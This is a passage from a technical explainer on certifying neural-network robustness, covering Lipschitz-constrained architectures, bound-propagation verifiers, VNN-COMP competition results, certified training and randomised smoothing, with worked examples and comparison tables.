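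The table compares models trained only on the original CIFAR-10 images. LiResNet is trained with a penalty on estimates of its blocks' Lipschitz constants, and BRONet uses orthogonal convolutions built with Fourier transforms.

| Model | Weights | Accuracy | Certified at 0.14 | Certified at 0.28 | Certified at 0.42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley | 21 million | 74.6% | 61.4% | 46.4% | 32.1% |
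| AOL | 136 million | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| SLL | 236 million | 73.3% | 64.8% | 55.7% | 47.1% |
| LiResNet | 83 million | 81.0% | 69.8% | 56.3% | 42.9% |
| BRONet | 68 million | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |

AOL has the lowest accuracy and the highest certified accuracy at the largest radius, as expected of a model that trades one for the other. The larger LipNeXt does worse than the smaller one at the two larger radii, which Hu and colleagues attribute to overfitting on a small dataset. When trained with extra images from a generative model, a LipNeXt with 512 million weights reached 92.7% accuracy and certified accuracies of 81.7%, 68.6% and 55.8% at the three radii. BRONet's design, also trained with such images, reached 87.2% accuracy and certified accuracies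 of 78.3%, 67.4% and 54.5%.

ImageNet, with larger photographs in 1,000 classes, is much harder. Hu and colleagues trained separate networks for radii of 0.14 and 1.

| Model | Weights | Accuracy, trained for 0.14 | Certified at 0.14 | Accuracy, trained for 1 | Certified at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 45.6% | 35.0% | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| BRONet | 86 million | 49.3% | 37.6% | – | – |
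| BRONet with generated images | 86 million | 52.3% | 40.7% | – | – |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 55.9% | 40.3% | 40.2% | 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 57.0% | 41.2% | 41.0% | 22.4% |

LipNeXt leads clearly at the larger radius. At the smaller one, it certifies only half a percentage point more than BRONet with generated images, though BRONet has about a twentieth of the weights. The two-billion-weight design's accuracy is 16 points lower when it is trained for a radius of 1.

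### Can the plain product bound compete?

Kuang and colleagues' penalty on the product bound, described earlier, can also tighten the bound during training. They argue that special layers may therefore be unnecessary, and combine the penalty with a new activation that replaces each value x with the pair (cos x, sin x). The slopes of the pair are −sin x and cos x, whose squares add up to 1 for every x, so the activation preserves small distances. It also makes separate biases unnecessary, which removes one reason product bounds are loose.

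They compared it with Sandwich, AOL, SLL and CPL (a simpler relative of SLL) on the same digit task and the same ten limits. The new network had the lowest training loss at seven limits, and CPL had the lowest at the three strictest. At the loosest limit, the new network's loss was 2.5 times lower than Sandwich's. An ordinary ReLU network trained with the same penalty also had a lower loss than Sandwich at the three loosest limits, but its loss was 7.5 times higher than Sandwich's at the strictest.

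In a second test, networks with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 compressed and reconstructed the digits. The new network's error was 12% to 24% lower than that of principal component analysis, the best linear method, which the other nonlinear networks at best roughly matched.

These results show that the product bound is a workable training target, but not that it would match LipNeXt on photographs. The digit classifiers were almost equally accurate on test images despite their different losses, and Kuang and colleagues did not report certified accuracy.

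### Which functions fit under the limit

Bounding each layer's norm can exclude functions that satisfy the overall Lipschitz bound. In a network with one input, one hidden layer of ReLUs and weight matrices of norm at most 1, the slope at any point is the sum of uᵢvᵢ over the active units, where uᵢ and vᵢ are the incoming and outgoing weights of unit i. The steepest upward slope is at most the sum of the positive products, and the steepest downward slope is at most the total size of the negative ones. Together, the two slopes therefore add up to at most |u₁v₁| + |u₂v₂| + …, which is at most 1. The function |x| falls and rises with slope 1, a total of 2, so the largest multiple of it that such a network can represent is |x|/2. *Approximation bounds for norm constrained deep neural networks* (Maiale, Trofimova and De Marinis, 2025) cites a more general result that ReLU networks under certain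 weight limits cannot approximate |x|.

Gouk and colleagues trained ReLU networks on sin(x) plus a small, fast ripple. With each layer's Lipschitz constant limited to 1, the networks failed to fit even the sine, whose slope never exceeds 1. They suspected the optimiser, but the cause may be that the sine both rises and falls at full slope, which norm-bounded ReLU layers have difficulty reproducing.

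GroupSort activations, which sort small groups of values, solve the problem for |x|. With groups of two, they return the larger value and then the smaller. The first layer computes x/√2 and −x/√2, sorting gives |x|/√2 and −|x|/√2, and an output layer with weights 1/√2 and −1/√2 returns |x|. Both layers have norm 1. Brau and colleagues report a proof that GroupSort networks can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function with one output, but the proof limits the weights in the maximum norm and does not carry over directly to the Euclidean norm. A later proof covers ReLU residual networks, which add each layer's input to its output, as SLL does. It is unknown whether either result extends to several outputs.

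The gap in the Euclidean case also appears in practice. In *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations* (2023), AOL networks with ReLU, pairwise sorting or absolute value activations all failed to fit a simple N-shaped zigzag, while networks with an N-shaped activation succeeded.

### How many weights and how much data

A smooth fit to the training data may also need a very large network. Kuang and colleagues cite the law of robustness, a theorem by Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke. For n training examples with d input coordinates each, a network with p weights that fits the data must have a Lipschitz constant of at least about

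√(nd/p),

up to constants and logarithms. The theorem makes three assumptions:

- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, as points on a high-dimensional sphere of radius 1 do. An L-Lipschitz function then differs from its average by more than s with probability of at most about e^(−ds²/L²).
- The labels contain random noise, and the network fits them more closely than the noise level.
- The weights have moderate size and the output depends smoothly on them, so p weights give only about eᵖ distinguishable functions.

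The formula follows from a counting argument. To fit the noise in n labels, a fixed function must deviate in the right direction about n times, which happens with probability roughly e^(−nd/L²). There are only about eᵖ functions to choose from, so one of them is likely to fit the noise only if p is at least about nd/L².

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each, so nd is about 150 million. If we ignore the constants, a network with a million weights would have an L of at least about 12, and reaching L = 1 would take at least about 150 million weights. But real photographs may not satisfy isoperimetry in all 3,072 dimensions, and the theorem doesn't apply to a network that doesn't fit the noise. The law also gives only a minimum size, and a large network can still be very sensitive.

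A larger network cannot make up for too little training data. In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, Prach and Lampert (2024) construct a problem that is easy to learn but almost impossible to learn robustly. Every coordinate of the input except the last is randomly 1 or −1, and an arbitrary rule assigns a label to each pattern of these values. The last coordinate encodes the label as a tiny positive or negative number. An ordinary classifier uses only that number and is always right, but a tiny perturbation erases it. A robust classifier has to learn each pattern's label separately. With 17 coordinates there are 65,536 patterns, and after 1,000 examples no learning method averages more than 50.8% accuracy under perturbation. Each additional coordinate doubles the number of patterns.

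Photographs show a milder version of the same effect. Prach and Lampert found directions along which CIFAR-10 images barely vary but which still allow accurate classification. A small perturbation can erase the differences along these directions, so a robust network cannot rely on them. They also found that 1-Lipschitz networks can fit the training images robustly, and can classify new images well if robustness is not required. The difficulty is classifying new images both accurately and robustly. *N-Activations* had suggested a year earlier that fitting the training data was usually harder than generalizing. The larger LipNeXt overfits, which supports the later view, at least for networks of that size.

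According to Brau and colleagues, Prach and Lampert found that each doubling of the training set raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about five percentage points. If that rate held, a gain of 20 points would take 16 times as many images.

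## How are outputs certified over a region of inputs?

For a particular region, a program can often find a tighter output bound than the Lipschitz constant gives. It follows the whole set of inputs through the network and tracks which values each unit can take. The exact set of values soon becomes too complicated to store, so the program encloses it in a simpler set. The bound is sound because this simpler set contains every value the network can produce on the region, though it may also contain values the network never produces.

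### Intervals

Interval propagation stores a lower and an upper bound for each unit. On the square [−1, 1]², the example network's first two hidden units receive x₁ and x₂, which lie in [−1, 1], and the third receives x₂ − x₁, which lies in [−2, 2]. The ReLU turns these ranges into [0, 1], [0, 1] and [0, 2]. Adding them gives [0, 4], so the output is at most 4, though its true maximum is 3.

An output of 4 would need x₁ = 1 in the first unit and x₁ = −1 in the third. Intervals allow this because they don't record that both units depend on the same x₁. The simplest example of this error is x − x, which is always 0, but for x in [−1, 1], interval arithmetic subtracts one copy of [−1, 1] from another and gets [−2, 2].

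The same loss can keep a verifier from certifying a stable classifier. If the two scores are x + 1 and x, with x in [−1, 1], the first class always wins by 1. But the separate intervals for the scores, [0, 2] and [−1, 1], overlap, so they don't prove that the first class always wins. Verifiers therefore merge the subtraction into the last layer and bound the difference between the scores as a single output.

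Interval propagation takes only about twice as much computation as running the network once, but it overestimates the range of outputs. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) note in *CTBENCH*, a benchmark of methods for training networks that are easy to certify, that this overestimate grows exponentially with the number of layers.

### Straight lines

Linear relaxation keeps track of how each unit depends on the inputs. Suppose a ReLU's input z can lie anywhere between a negative number l and a positive number u. Over that range, the graph of the ReLU never rises above the straight line between its two end points, so

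ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The output of a ReLU unit with input z never falls below the line s·z, for any slope s from 0 to 1. If z doesn't change sign over the region, the unit needs no approximation, because its output equals z throughout the region or 0 throughout it.

For the example network, the upper lines are (x₁ + 1)/2, (x₂ + 1)/2 and (x₂ − x₁)/2 + 1. Their sum is x₂ + 2, because the x₁ terms cancel. Since x₂ ≤ 1, the output is at most 3, which is the true maximum.

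The lower bound depends on the slopes. With s = 0 for every unit, the output is at least 0, which is also exact. With s = 1, the lower lines sum to 2x₂, so the bound is only −2. The verification program α,β-CROWN improves the slopes by gradient ascent. Every choice of slopes gives a valid bound, so stopping early affects only how tight the bound is.

In a deeper network, the linear method CROWN works backwards from the output. To bound the output from above, it replaces each unit in the last hidden layer with its upper line if the unit's outgoing weight is positive, and with a lower line if the weight is negative. It then writes each unit's input in terms of the layer before and repeats the step until only the network's inputs remain. CROWN maximises the resulting linear function over a box by setting each input to its highest value if its coefficient is positive and its lowest if it is negative.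 The method needs l and u for every unit before it can draw the lines. It can compute them with intervals, or more tightly by applying the backward procedure to each layer in turn.

### Dual bounds

Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues (2018) take a different route in *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks*. They let the layers disagree with one another and use Lagrange multipliers to charge for the disagreement. In the example network, call the inputs of the hidden units z₁, z₂ and z₃, and let them vary freely within their ranges. For a single multiplier μ, the quantity to maximise is

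ReLU(z₁) + ReLU(z₂) + ReLU(z₃) + μ·[(x₁ − z₁) + (x₂ − z₂) + (x₂ − x₁ − z₃)].

In a real run of the network, all three differences are zero, so the expression equals the output. Its maximum over the larger set of free values is therefore at least the true maximum, whatever μ is. This maximum is also easy to compute, because each zᵢ now appears in separate terms and we can optimize each one independently.

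With μ = 0, the maximum is 4, which is the interval bound. With μ = 1/4 it is 3.5, and with μ = 1/2 it is 3, which is the linear bound. With μ = 1 it is 6, which is valid but looser than the interval bound. Finding the best multipliers is a convex problem, and the user can stop the search at any time and still have a valid bound. The method works for any activation function applied to each unit separately. It also works for any set of inputs over which a linear function is easy to maximise, such as all images that differ from a given one in at most k pixels.

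### What convex relaxations cannot capture

Drawing a separate line for each unit loses information about which combinations of values can occur. Take

h(x) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

on the same square. Its maximum is 2, at x₁ = 1. Intervals give 4. Both units' inputs range over [−2, 2], so the sum of their upper lines is x₁ + 2, and the linear bound is 3.

A multi-neuron relaxation bounds several units together. At the square's four corners, h equals 1 + x₁. Since h is convex, it cannot exceed 1 + x₁ anywhere in the square, so h ≤ 1 + x₁ ≤ 2, and 2 is the exact maximum. Bounding each unit with its own line cannot give this inequality, because it depends on the fact that the two units' inputs cannot both be near 2. Such inequalities are hard to find in large networks, where k units have up to 2ᵏ on/off patterns.

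Convexity limits even joint bounds. Consider a network whose first layer computes a = ReLU(x) and b = ReLU(−x), and whose later layers compute the smaller of the two, a − ReLU(a − b). One of a and b is always zero, so the output is zero for every x. On the interval [−1, 1], the first layer produces (1, 0) at x = 1 and (0, 1) at x = −1. Any convex set that contains both pairs also contains their midpoint (½, ½), where the later layers output ½. A method that passes only a convex set from one layer to the next therefore cannot prove an upper bound below ½, however tightly that set encloses the first layer's outputs.

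Baader and colleagues (2024) proved in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* that single-unit relaxations cannot give exact bounds on every box even for a function as simple as the larger of two inputs, whichever ReLU network computes it. Yuhao Mao and colleagues (2026) showed that multi-neuron relaxations are also inexact for some networks, however many units they treat together, but become exact if the program divides the region suitably. In the example above, one cut at x = 0 is enough. On each side, the pairs (a, b) form a straight line, and the bound is 0.

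### Branch and bound

Branch and bound, which the exact methods for Lipschitz constants also use, makes such cuts wherever the current bound is too loose. Suppose the task is to prove that h never exceeds 2.5. The linear bound of 3 is not enough, so the program considers two cases for the first unit:

- If the first unit is off, only ReLU(x₁ − x₂) remains. It is at most 2, and this case is finished.
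- If the first unit is on, the bound is still 3. The program splits this case again, according to the second unit. With both units on, h equals 2x₁. With only the first on, it equals x₁ + x₂. Both are at most 2, which completes the proof.

The program can also split the inputs. Cutting the example network's square along x₁ = 0 lowers the interval bound from 4 to 3, because x₁ can no longer be positive in one unit and negative in another. This works well when the network has few inputs. For images, splitting on the state of the hidden units usually works better.

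Once every unit's state is fixed, the network is affine and a linear program gives the exact maximum. Given enough time, the search therefore either proves the limit or finds an input that violates it, but the worst case takes exponential time. Most verifiers first run a quick adversarial search for a counterexample, which can settle the cases where the limit fails.

### Why larger regions are harder

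When ranges are wider, more units can switch, and each of those units loosens the bounds. The table gives bounds on h over boxes centred at (0.5, 0), in which each input can vary by up to r from the centre.

| r | True maximum | Linear bound | Interval bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 0.25 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.25 | 3 |
| 1 | 3 | 3.75 | 5 |

Up to r = 0.25, both units stay on throughout the box and the linear bound is exact. Beyond that, its error grows in proportion to r − 0.25. In a deep network, looser bounds in one layer also widen the computed ranges in the next, so even more units appear able to switch on or off.

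Covering all inputs with small boxes is rarely practical. A typical certificate for a small colour photograph lets each of its 3,072 pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 1, change by up to 2/255. Covering every possible image would take about 10⁵⁵⁴⁹ boxes of that size. Most image certificates therefore cover only inputs close to one given photograph and do not apply to the next photograph a user submits.

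Full coverage is practical when a network has few inputs. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of tasks in which tools had to check a safety condition for a controlled machine over its whole bounded state space, which had two to six dimensions. α,β-CROWN settled all 12 cases.

### What verifiers can handle

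The annual competition VNN-COMP compares verifiers on cloud computers of equal cost. Each case consists of a network, a region, a property and a time limit. A tool solves the case by proving the property or by returning a valid counterexample. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report the latest results in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The main track had 3,373 cases, and α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of them, or 94%. It proved the property in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample in 1,182. The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on some of the tasks, with time limits averaged over each task's cases.

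| Task | Inputs | Weights | Time limit | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output bounds on the square [−2, 2]² | 2 | 17,000 to 67 million | 10 min | 20 | 12 | 0 |
| Stability of a drone controller | 6 | 275 | 27 s | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Classifying sentences | 30 | 4,000 | 20 s | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Logic formulas encoded as networks | 2 to 100 | 100 to 35,000 | 100 s | 50 | 50 | 0 |
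| Power-grid control | 22 to 402 | 4,000 to 680,000 | 10 min | 62 | 6 | 1 |
| Photographs in 200 classes | 9,408 | 3.6 million | 100 s | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Large photographs (VGG-16) | 150,528 | 138 million | 20 min | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The first task is to bound a network's output over every input in a square, which is the problem this subject starts from. The networks have a special structure suited to fast verification, and with only two inputs, a verifier can split the square directly. The logic task uses 3-SAT, the same problem used in the hardness proofs. Random formulas with at most 100 variables can be solved in practice, but the theorems concern how solving time grows for larger formulas.

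A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to certify. VGG-16 has far more weights than any other network in the table, but some of its cases allow only a single pixel to change. The 200-class photograph task is harder partly because the α,β-CROWN team, which proposed it, removed images that plain CROWN could certify. On a similar 100-class task, α,β-CROWN solved only 129 of 200 cases in 2025.

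Verification tools have improved greatly on small networks. The best-known test uses 45 aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 hidden units each. When researchers first tried to verify their properties, some cases took days and others never finished. In 2025, three tools solved all 186 cases with a limit of about two minutes per case.

SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, searches for counterexamples and then computes linear bounds without splitting. In 2026 it proved 544 properties, about a quarter as many as α,β-CROWN. The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108 cases. Its developers wrote it in two months with the AI coding agent Claude Code.

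### Putting the bound into the training loss

Many networks that verifiers handle well come from certified training, which includes the bound in the loss so that the trained network is easier to bound. For each training image, the program bounds how far each wrong class's score could exceed the right class's score anywhere in the region. Putting these bounds into the usual classification loss gives an upper bound on the worst-case loss, which gradient descent then lowers.

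The bound used in training can restrict the network more than the output limit requires. Suppose the example network's third unit has output weight w instead of 1, and the output must not exceed 2.5.

| w | True maximum | Interval bound | Linear bound | Linear bound after a cut at x₁ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.25 | 2.17 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | 2.33 |
| 0.75 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 2.75 | 2.5 |

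If the interval bound has to meet the limit, w can be at most 0.25. A linear check allows 0.5, and a single split allows 0.75, the largest weight that satisfies the limit. A developer with a strong final verifier can therefore constrain the weights less during training.

### The training radius ε

The radius ε sets the size of the region that the training loss covers. For images, it is normally the largest change allowed in each pixel value. Training with a larger ε can give a stronger guarantee, but it restricts the network to fewer functions.

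Training rarely starts at the full radius because, in an untrained deep network, interval bounds over a wide region can be so loose that the loss depends mostly on their width and hardly on the images. Mao and colleagues start at ε = 0, where the certified loss equals the ordinary loss, and gradually raise ε to the target. They then continue training at the target radius, lowering the learning rate twice. They also scale the initial weights so that the intervals do not widen from layer to layer.

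A poor warm-up can cause a lasting loss of accuracy. Interval training tends to switch units off, because a unit that is off over the whole region adds nothing to the width of the bound. These units are hard to revive later, when the network needs them for accuracy.

A developer can train at one radius ε and certify at another, or use several radii within the training loss. SABR, for example, first searches the full box for an adversarial input, then propagates intervals only through a smaller box around it.

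### The mixture weight α

A simple way to make certified training less strict is to mix two losses:

(1 − α)·adversarial loss + α·certified loss.

The adversarial loss comes from the worst input that a search finds, so it never exceeds the true worst-case loss. The certified loss, computed from interval bounds, is never below the true worst-case loss. The method mixes the two losses, with weight α on the certified loss, so α = 0 gives ordinary adversarial training and α = 1 gives pure interval training. In between, the mixture can underestimate or overestimate the true worst-case loss. For example, if the adversarial loss is 1, the true worst-case loss is 1.2 and the certified loss is 3, the mixture equals the true worst-case loss at α = 0.1, underestimates it for smaller α and overestimates it for larger α.

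The proof for each test image comes from running a sound verifier on the finished network, and α affects only how likely that check is to succeed. A low mixed loss is not a proof because, even at α = 1, it is an average over training images and doesn't establish what happens around a new one. A useful weight on the interval loss can be very small, such as the 0.01 that the α,β-CROWN team used to train one of the competition's image classifiers.

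Mao and colleagues compared the methods using the same seven-layer architecture and carefully tuned settings. The mixed method in the table is MTL-IBP, whose weight they tuned for each task. They limited the verifier to 1,000 seconds per image.

| Images | ε | Training | Accuracy | Certified | Correct under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.3 | Adversarial (α = 0) | 99.4% | about 0% | 93.8% |
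| Handwritten digits | 0.3 | Mixed | 98.7% | 93.9% | 94.6% |
| Handwritten digits | 0.3 | Interval (α = 1) | 98.5% | 93.8% | 94.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | Adversarial (α = 0) | 88.7% | about 0% | 72.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | Mixed | 78.8% | 64.4% | 67.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | Interval (α = 1) | 67.5% | 56.0% | 56.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Adversarial (α = 0) | 78.7% | about 0% | 35.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Mixed | 54.3% | 35.4% | 36.0% |
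| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Interval (α = 1) | 48.5% | 35.3% | 35.5% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | Adversarial (α = 0) | 46.8% | about 0% | 33.2% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | Mixed | 36.0% | 27.7% | 28.5% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | Interval (α = 1) | 26.8% | 19.8% | 19.8% |

The last two columns give upper and lower bounds on the share of images that the network classifies correctly under every perturbation of the given size. For interval training on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, that share lies between 56.0% and 56.1%. For adversarial training, it could be anywhere up to 72.4%. The "about 0%" means that the verifier certified none of the first ten images in time, so those networks may be quite robust, but this has not been proved.

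Mixing helps more at small radii. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, it adds 11 points of accuracy and 8 points of certified accuracy over pure interval training. At 8/255, it adds 6 points of accuracy and almost no certified accuracy. Tuning interval training properly shrank the apparent advantage of newer methods. On digits at a radius of 0.3, the best newer method had seemed to reduce certified error by 8% relative to interval training, but the reduction fell to 2.5% in the fair comparison.

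Some images seem to be hard for every method. On digit images with perturbations of up to 0.3, six networks trained in different ways all failed on the same 452 of 10,000 test images. If their failures were independent, the expected number of shared failures would be close to zero.

Ladner and colleagues report newer networks trained with the same mixed method and checked with α,β-CROWN, again with 1,000 seconds per image.

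| Images | ε | Network | Accuracy | Certified | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | Standard width | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Standard width | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | Standard width | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

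Accuracy has risen by up to about 7 points since *CTBENCH*, but certified accuracy at 8/255 has hardly moved. At 2/255, the final check now limits certified accuracy. The wide network's certified accuracy is 60.3%, but it would be 74.6% if all the undecided images were safe. Across the six networks, 2,994 checks ran out of time, using about 35 days of computation in total.

These percentages are not directly comparable with those of Lipschitz networks, which use Euclidean distance. A change of 2/255 in all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image has a Euclidean length of 0.43. At a radius of 0.42, LipNeXt certified up to 55.8%, less than the 66.0% in the table. But a Euclidean ball of that radius also includes much larger changes to a few pixels, which the box certificate doesn't cover.

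### Why looser bounds can train better networks

Surprisingly, researchers have often found that using a tighter bound in the loss produces a worse network. The most successful methods still build on intervals, which give the loosest bounds.

One explanation is that tighter bounds can be harder to optimise. For a unit whose input z ranges over [l, u], a common linear relaxation uses z as the lower line if u is larger than −l, and 0 otherwise. If the range is [−1, 1.01], the lower line is z and the unit's lower bound is −1. If a tiny change in the weights shifts the range to [−1.01, 1], the lower line becomes 0 and the bound jumps to 0. Such jumps can disrupt gradient descent, which relies on small steps having small effects. Interval bounds don't jump in this way because they change continuously with the weights.

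Evidence for the "paradox of certified training" is mixed, because training with tighter bounds certifies more images than interval training on some tasks and fewer on others. CROWN-IBP uses intervals for the hidden layers and tighter linear bounds for the output. When both methods were tuned equally, CROWN-IBP certified more images than interval training on three of Mao and colleagues' five tasks, including TinyImageNet (22.1% against 19.8%). It certified fewer on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255 (32.6% against 35.3%).

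Interval training also changes the network so that interval bounds are tighter. Mao and colleagues measured this with the ratio of the best possible bound's width to the interval bound's width, using a linear approximation of the network. A ratio near 1 means that the interval bounds are almost exact, which requires strong restrictions on the weights. At small radii, the networks with the highest certified accuracy had ratios near 0. Their weights were less restricted, and the final verifier compensated for the loose interval bounds. At large radii, the relation was less clear, and relaxing the restrictions carelessly could lower certified accuracy.

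This helps to explain why the best methods at small radii train on losses that are not sound bounds. TAPS, for example, uses intervals for the first part of the network and an adversarial search for the rest, so that the intervals' overestimate and the search's underestimate partly cancel. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, TAPS certified 61.3% of the images, SABR 63.6% and a combination of the two 64.2%, compared with 56.0% for pure interval training.

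Certified training also shortens the final search, because branch and bound has to split only on units that can switch. On digits at a radius of 0.1, interval training left about a third as many of these units as a strong form of adversarial training.

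## What does averaging over random noise guarantee?

The methods for certifying regions compute with the network's weights, and their bounds loosen as the network grows. Randomised smoothing only needs to run the network. It replaces f by its average over noisy copies of the input,

g(x) = average of f(x + ε),

where each coordinate of the noise ε is an independent normal random number with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The guarantee covers g, the smoothed function, which changes gradually even where f jumps.

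### From an output bound to a sensitivity bound

Suppose the Euclidean norm of f is at most B everywhere. A small step of the input in a direction u, where u has length 1, shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. Copies ahead of the input become more likely and copies behind it less likely, at a rate of (u·ε)/σ² relative to their density. The slope of g in that direction is therefore the average of

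f(x + ε)·(u·ε)/σ².

Its norm is at most B/σ² times the average size of u·ε. Since u·ε is a single normal number with standard deviation σ, its average size is σ√(2/π), however many coordinates the input has. This gives

Lipschitz constant of g ≤ B·√(2/π)/σ,

or about 1.6 for B = 1 and σ = 0.5. The argument uses no other property of f, which can have any architecture and any number of jumps. Salman and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, prove the bound for a single output. Pautov, Kuznetsova and colleagues (2022), in *Smoothed Embeddings for Certified Few-Shot Learning*, obtain the same constant for vector outputs of length 1.

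A function that jumps from −B to B at a straight boundary reaches the bound exactly. If the outputs lie between 0 and 1, subtracting ½ lowers B from 1 to ½, which halves the constant to 1/(σ√(2π)). *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Certifiably Robust Classifier* (2024) gives an even smaller constant when f itself has a known Lipschitz constant, because f then cannot jump.

The output bound must hold on the whole space, because noise can move an input outside any box. The example network has no such bound, and smoothing leaves its Lipschitz constant at √5 ≈ 2.24. Capping the output at 2 keeps it between 0 and 2 on the whole plane, so subtracting 1 gives B = 1. The cap alone did not lower the Lipschitz constant, but the cap and noise of σ = 0.5 together lower it to at most 1.6. At σ = 0.25 the formula gives a limit of 3.19, but the constant is still at most √5 because averaging shifted copies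 of a function never makes it steeper. The formula improves on √5 once σ exceeds about 0.36.

Smoothing also changes the outputs. At the origin, the uncapped example network outputs 0, but its average over noise with σ = 0.5 is 0.68, because noise can only raise the output there.

### The certificate for a classifier

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, apply the idea to classification. Their smoothed classifier returns the class that the network picks most often on noisy copies of the input. Let pA be the probability of that class and pB the probability of the runner-up. No perturbation with a Euclidean length below

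R = (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

changes the answer, where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal number is below t. For pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the two terms are 1.28 and −1.28, so R is 0.32 at σ = 0.25 and 0.64 at σ = 0.5.

The Lipschitz bound alone guarantees a smaller radius. Each probability changes by at most 1/(σ√(2π)) per unit of distance, which gives a radius of 0.50 at σ = 0.5 for the same votes, and never more than 1.25σ even for a unanimous vote. But a probability can change at the full rate only when it is near one half. The worst case for a class with 90% of the vote is a straight boundary at distance 1.28σ. After the input moves a distance r straight towards the boundary, the class's share is Φ(1.28 − r/σ), which falls to one half only when the input reaches the boundary. Salman and colleagues express this as a Lipschitz bound of 1/σ on Φ⁻¹(p). Since the boundary could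 be straight, nobody can prove a larger radius from pA and pB alone.

### Estimating the vote

For a neural network, pA has no usable formula, so a program estimates it by sampling. In the procedure of Cohen and colleagues, the program

1. runs the network on 100 noisy copies and notes the most frequent class;
2. runs it on 100,000 fresh copies and counts the votes for that class;
3. computes a lower confidence limit for pA that is too high with probability at most 0.1%;
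4. takes 1 − pA as the limit for pB and returns R = σ·Φ⁻¹(pA), or abstains if the lower limit is not above one half.

With 90,000 of 100,000 votes, the lower limit on pA is 0.897 and the radius at σ = 0.5 is 0.63. With 900 of 1,000 votes, the radius falls to 0.56. The number of noisy copies sampled also caps the radius. If all 100,000 copies agree, the lower limit on pA is 0.99993 and the radius is 3.8σ, even if the true radius is infinite. With 10,000 copies, the cap is 3.2σ.

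The 0.1% is the chance, for each input, that the program returns a radius within which the smoothed classifier's answer changes. Across 10,000 images, the expected number of false certificates is at most ten. Chance enters only through the estimate of pA. If that estimate is valid, the theorem covers every perturbation in the ball, including one chosen by an opponent, whereas random tests of a domain can miss a small region of bad inputs. The opponent must not know the noise in advance, so the program draws new noise for every query.

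The guarantee does not cover the original network, which may misclassify inputs in a thin region beside the original input. If only one noisy copy in a thousand falls in that region, it hardly affects the vote. The developer therefore has to deploy the vote itself. Cohen and colleagues found that predicting a class without certifying a radius takes fewer noisy copies. With 100 copies, a prediction on ImageNet took 0.15 seconds, and the program abstained on 12% of images because the vote was too close. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. An opponent can also cause abstentions by moving an input close to the edge of its certified ball.

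Using 1 − pA for the runner-up makes the radius smaller than necessary when the other votes are spread out. If one class has half the votes and five others have a tenth each, the shortcut gives a radius of 0, while the exact formula gives 0.64σ. Bounding every class separately requires dividing the permitted error among up to 1,000 classes, which loosens each limit. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) describes a method that typically behaves as if there were only three to five classes and needs no extra computation on the network.

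Discarding noisy copies on which the network has low confidence can make the certificate false. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) gives an example on a line with σ = 1, where the system keeps only copies below −1, which the network classifies as "left", and copies above 1, which it classifies as "right". At −0.1, 57.6% of the kept copies are "left", and the formula gives a radius of 0.19, but the answer changes at 0, which is 0.1 away. Counting the discarded copies as well gives shares of 18.4% for "left" and 13.6% for "right", and the correct radius of 0.1. The ordinary formula remains valid if the system keeps exactly the copies in a fixed convex set, such as a box.

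### The noise level σ

Doubling σ would double the radius if the probabilities stayed the same, but more noise carries more copies across the decision boundary. For example, a network that takes a single number as input might answer A between −1 and 1 and B elsewhere, and the input to certify might be 0, which is at distance 1 from the boundary.

| σ | Share of votes for A | Radius from the exact share | Typical radius from 100,000 copies |
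|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | almost 100% | 0.99 | 0.38 |
| 0.25 | 99.99% | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| 0.5 | 95.4% | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 68.3% | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| 1.5 | 49.5% | none, the answer is B | none |

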